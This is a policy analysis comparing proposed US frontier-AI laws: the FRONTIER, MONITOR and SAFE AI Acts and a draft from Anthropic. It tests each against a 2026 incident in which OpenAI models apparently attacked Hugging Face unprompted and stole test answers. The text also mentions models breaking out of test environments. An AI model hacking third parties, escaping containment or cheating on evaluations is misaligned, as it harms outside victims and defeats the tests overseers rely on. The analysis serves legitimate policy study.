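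The draft's rules for frontier models relied on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would audit developers under government supervision. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that these audits came after training and that no federal agency could veto a release. The draft gave $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that it also overrode state laws on AI model development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all objected to the draft. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

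Obernolte introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the new bill sorted developers into three tiers, gave the government emergency authority over dangerous models and narrowed the override of state laws.

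The incident probably did not prompt the bill's emergency authority. The bill's text is dated 22 July, one day after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the breach, and the emergency authority runs to 17 pages of deadlines, hearings and appeals, too much to write overnight. "Critical safety incident" was already a defined term in June, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that in late August one of the cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still trying to add language on containing AI systems because of the incident. The sponsors had probably settled the main provisions before they could have known whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

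### How the July text works

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model, as California's SB 53 does, by training compute above 10^26 operations. Duties then grow with the size of the developer, measured over the previous 36 months:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model it releases and report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether it follows that framework.
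- A very large frontier developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a licensed IVO, which judges whether the framework is good enough and reports at least every six months.

The bill's reporting duty fixes the two worst gaps in SB 53. Developers must report stolen model weights and "loss of control" even if nobody is hurt. They must report within 72 hours of learning facts that support "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so they cannot wait until they finish investigating. But the bill does not define loss of control, and it copies SB 53's narrow wording on deceptive models.

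Emergency orders can cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The Secretary of Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", but can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. If the Secretary serves one on 1 March, the company has ten days, until 11 March, to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while it is in effect, which leaves five days after the decision deadline. A Secretary who misses that date cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison.

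A careful reader could have found several faults in the text before any incident tested it. The bill tells the Under Secretary of Commerce to set the compute threshold wherever it best captures dangerous models, taking account of better algorithms, but it lets the Under Secretary only raise the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed, so the Under Secretary could conclude that the threshold should fall and have no power to lower it. European drafters let the Commission move the EU's threshold in either direction.

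The two upper tiers cover only laboratories that meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on a model for its own research and sold almost nothing would fall into neither tier, so it would need no safety framework or audit. It would use the model only internally, which outsiders find hardest to observe.

The bill overrides state laws from the day of enactment, but the duties it imposes start later. The Commerce Department has 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. Until then, states could no longer enforce their own reporting duties and developers would have nowhere to file a federal report, though they would still have to tell law enforcement about imminent danger to life. Adam's Law in California contains the same kind of gap. The override covers only state laws that impose "new" obligations, and the bill does not specify the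 date after which an obligation counts as new. California could argue that SB 53, which is already in force, imposes nothing new.

IVOs apply a vague standard. A developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO may therefore accept more danger from a model that is expected to be more useful, and the developer will often supply the forecast of benefits. An IVO has reason to be strict because it can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, but it also has reason to be lenient because victims can sue it only for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures somebody.

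Some mistakes are clerical. Several provisions refer to lettered subsections of section 2, which contains only numbered paragraphs. The letters match the numbers in order, so a court could work out what Congress meant.

### What legislators wrote after the incident

The fastest response was the Lieu–Moran AI Kill Switch Act, introduced within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Framework (2026). On 21 July, the day of the announcement, Senator Mark Warner unveiled a package that included pre-release safety tests, so he must have prepared it earlier.

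By September, senators from both parties were close to introducing a bill of their own (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Their draft would have put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, it was not among the leading bills. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

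On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about the coming framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, and the other signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. They cited the summer's incidents and the accounts of whistleblowers, and made three demands:

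- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should examine models before companies deploy them, internally or externally.
- Federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed.

The signatories accepted that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency, but argued that companies still decide how far it goes. Their third demand had the clearest effect, or at least most closely matched what followed. The June draft, the July bill and the Senate draft would all have overridden state laws, but none of the three leading bills in December would override stronger state laws.

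On 7 October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. An Anthropic spokesperson said it would put into law the policies the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws such as SB 53, but it differed on several points, including giving the government less power to stop a model.

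On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, Targeted News Service reported. Obernolte, who sponsored the original, was not formally attached to the new version. The same day, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The sponsors turned the outline into a discussion draft by early December. That week, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act.

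The incident was not the only influence on these bills. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office says it responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to slow automated AI development. The SAFE AI Act goes further on the same subject.

### The proposals compared

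*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three bills. An earlier article in the same newsletter, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), examines Anthropic's draft. In the table, the FRONTIER column follows the July text except in the last row. A dash marks a point that the two articles leave out.

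| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations; heavier duties by revenue and AI spending | Advanced models | Frontier models | Frontier models |
| Internal use | Covered by emergency orders and IVO reviews | Approval is for release | Tests before internal deployment | An order can stop use as well as release |
| What stops a model | The Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | The regulator withholds approval | The Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous | A federal court agrees that it poses an imminent risk to more than 50 people or of $1 billion in damage |
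| Who tests | Private IVOs with a federal licence | Private IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private evaluators who certify themselves |
| Developer's liability to victims | Nothing new | — | For a model's unintended actions against third parties | — |
| What an agency may set | Can raise thresholds but not lower them; sets the minimum content of frameworks | — | Safety standards; limits on growth in capabilities | No standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
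| Start | Emergency orders at once; incident reports within 180 days; frameworks and audits after a year | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | — |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden in July, kept in the revision | Kept | Kept | Overridden |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills and the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive, because it sets no binding safety standards. MONITOR would create a full licensing system.

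Of the three bills, only SAFE directly addresses the pace of AI development. CAISI could require a company to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to develop a model, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The power to limit inputs could also cover compute, which officials can count. Growth in capabilities is harder to limit because two tests of the same model can give different rates, and a company would need to know before training which test counts.

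### Running the Hugging Face incident through the bills

The July version of the FRONTIER Act fits the reporting problem well, but every step described here depends on the models having crossed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which they may not have. If they had, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control within 72 hours, although it could have disputed that it had lost control. As a very large developer, OpenAI would also have had an IVO. The Under Secretary could have ordered a special assessment after the incident, and the IVO would have had seven days to file a supplemental report once it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

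An order to stop the models would have been harder to justify. The event fits two of the listed routes to catastrophe, as it does under SB 53, but the Secretary would also have needed to find a material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI would have disputed that finding by arguing that its models had only stolen some test answers.

MONITOR's approval requirement would probably have made little difference, because one of the models had already passed a similar check. In July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, and less than two weeks later OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that had attacked Hugging Face. The other model was unreleased, so it would not yet have needed approval. A licensing law would apply to this kind of incident only if its conditions also covered how a company tests its models.

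SAFE would have put government evaluators inside OpenAI to test models before deployment. Running a model in a hacking test is not clearly deployment, even internal deployment, so the published description doesn't guarantee that they would have inspected the test environment. Its liability rule fits the incident much better, because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, which as a third party could have sued OpenAI for its losses. No other draft in the table is known to give the victim that right.

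Anthropic's draft contains provisions on containment failures, which Hashim counts among its improvements on the FRONTIER Act. But the draft's power to stop a model would almost certainly not have applied to the July 2026 incident. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge that the models posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the judge would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators.

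### The objection about start-ups

David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's first AI adviser, has objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations, the figure Anthropic recommends, would cover start-ups. He is right that a well-funded start-up can afford to reach it. On Heim and Koessler's figures, training a model with 10^25 operations would occupy about 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for a year.

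A bill can answer him by combining a compute threshold with a measure of company size. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act emphasise that it ties coverage to large investments in AI, which spares smaller companies unnecessary red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The spending test, set at $1 billion over three years, would exempt nearly every start-up from the framework and audit requirements. The remaining duties, to report each new model and any incident, cost little.

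The July bill applies this reasoning to a threshold of 10^26, which affects few start-ups anyway. The reasoning would make more sense at 10^25, where the compute test would cover more of the strong models that efficient companies train and the spending test would still protect small firms. Dropping the revenue condition would then close the loophole for laboratories that sell nothing.

### Whether the bar for stopping a model is too high

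Safety advocates object that a bar of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage comes too late. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this objection because it covers risk, so the government need not wait for anyone to die. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, and an imminent one as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Read literally, any material risk of catastrophe that exists today qualifies as imminent, even if the disaster itself is years away. A court might reject that reading because the word "imminent" would then add almost nothing.

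The advocates have a stronger case on how the bill counts harm. The damage must come from a single incident. If an agent stole $2 billion by taking $1 million from each of 2,000 companies, a developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident. The bill also doesn't count a fall in share price as property damage, so an attack that erased $5 billion of a company's market value would not meet the threshold from that loss alone.

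A high bar for shutdowns is defensible because stopping a widely used model disrupts everyone who depends on it, and officials could misuse the power against a company they dislike. The same bar makes much less sense for reporting incidents to the government, which is why the FRONTIER Act's reporting duty is better drafted than SB 53's. A middle course would be to let officials restrict a particular use of a model at a lower level of risk, while keeping the high bar for a complete halt. The July text already allows partial orders but applies the same bar to them.

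Critics directed most of their anger at Anthropic's draft. Under the draft, the bar comes with a court hearing at which the judge must consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Because the draft also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, Calvin thinks it would probably make such orders harder to get than they are now. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to report it, so one who found it in the first week of a long assessment could apparently wait.

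The evaluators may be a weak point because they would certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act limits that competition by requiring a licence that the government can revoke.

Anthropic's wish to involve a judge is understandable, because a hostile official could abuse a power that needs no court approval. Hashim, who criticises the draft harshly, describes the company as the target of "a capricious executive branch". But a court could review an order quickly after it takes effect, as the FRONTIER Act provides for final orders, so that a dangerous model would not stay in use while the case is argued. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough"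 and that the company would revise it.

### SAFE's liability rule and open weights

Critics of the SAFE AI Act say that its liability rule would end the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot correct or recall downloaded copies, but could still have to pay for what they do on other people's computers, a risk that insurers would find hard to price.

How far the rule would go depends on whose intentions make an action "unintended". Suppose a criminal downloads an open model and tells it to break into a hospital's network, which the developer did not intend. If the developer's intentions count, the developer is liable for every misuse, and the critics are probably right. If the user's intentions count, the developer is liable only when a model does something that nobody asked for, as in July.

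The narrower reading still leaves the harder case of a small business that installs an open model as an office assistant and gives it too many permissions. The model deletes a supplier's records while doing office work, though nobody intended the damage. The business chose the permissions and could have prevented the damage most easily, which is an argument for making it share the liability. The Senate's September draft used a duty of care, under which a developer would normally be at fault only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions. That would reduce the legal risk of releasing open models, but a victim such as Hugging Face would have to prove what went wrong inside another company's laboratory.

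Supporters of SAFE can fairly answer that somebody has to bear the loss and that Hugging Face did nothing to cause it. A liability rule also works where a definition fails, because a court can find that a model broke into a company without deciding whether the model was deceptive or how many operations its training used. The best compromise would hold developers strictly liable for systems they run themselves, and liable for open models only if they released them without reasonable testing.

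### The 18-month delay

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. Hashim and colleagues call this the bill's biggest problem, given how fast the technology moves. Congress has not passed the bill, so the wait will be longer than 18 months. Any bill that fails to pass before the current Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one, which Democrats will control. If the SAFE AI Act became law in April 2027, most of its duties would begin in October 2028.

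Some of the delay is hard to avoid, because CAISI would have to write safety standards and compete with AI companies to hire people who can test frontier models. Rushing the standards could produce the kind of faulty definitions that California and Colorado had to correct. But a long delay also creates a risk that legislators will replace the law before anyone enforces it, as Colorado's did after postponing their AI law.

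The emergency power would start almost at once, before evaluators were in place to tell the Secretary which models were dangerous. For 18 months, the Secretary would depend on what companies volunteered and what reporters found.

Duties that need no technical standards could start much sooner. SB 53's reporting duty, for example, began about three months after Newsom signed the law. Congress could set a similarly early start for incident reports and the publication of safety frameworks, and keep the 18 months for testing.

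### What the White House already requires

The Trump administration has acted without waiting for a statute. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, regards this as formalising a practice in which the government approves the public release of frontier models. Hashim and colleagues likewise say that MONITOR's licensing system would, in effect, put the administration's current approach into law.

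Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That is much faster than any of the bills would require; the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed a year for ordinary audits and longer for IVOs. The short deadline is risky because no licensing system for auditors exists yet. Unless the SI Force also sets standards for auditors, companies can choose undemanding ones, a problem Bullock foresaw in Anthropic's draft.

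Congress has not passed a law that specifically requires these audits or approvals. A company that missed the December deadline would therefore be more likely to face political pressure than a fine, and a future president could drop the requirement. The approvals are similarly weak because OpenAI agreed to the limited preview, and no court has ruled on what would happen if a company refused. Outsiders also cannot check whether the government treats competing companies alike, because it has not published its criteria.

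The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have sharply limited this practice. It makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action with that "purpose or effect", so it might cover an informal request that a company felt unable to refuse. An administration could still argue that it was acting on some lesser risk.
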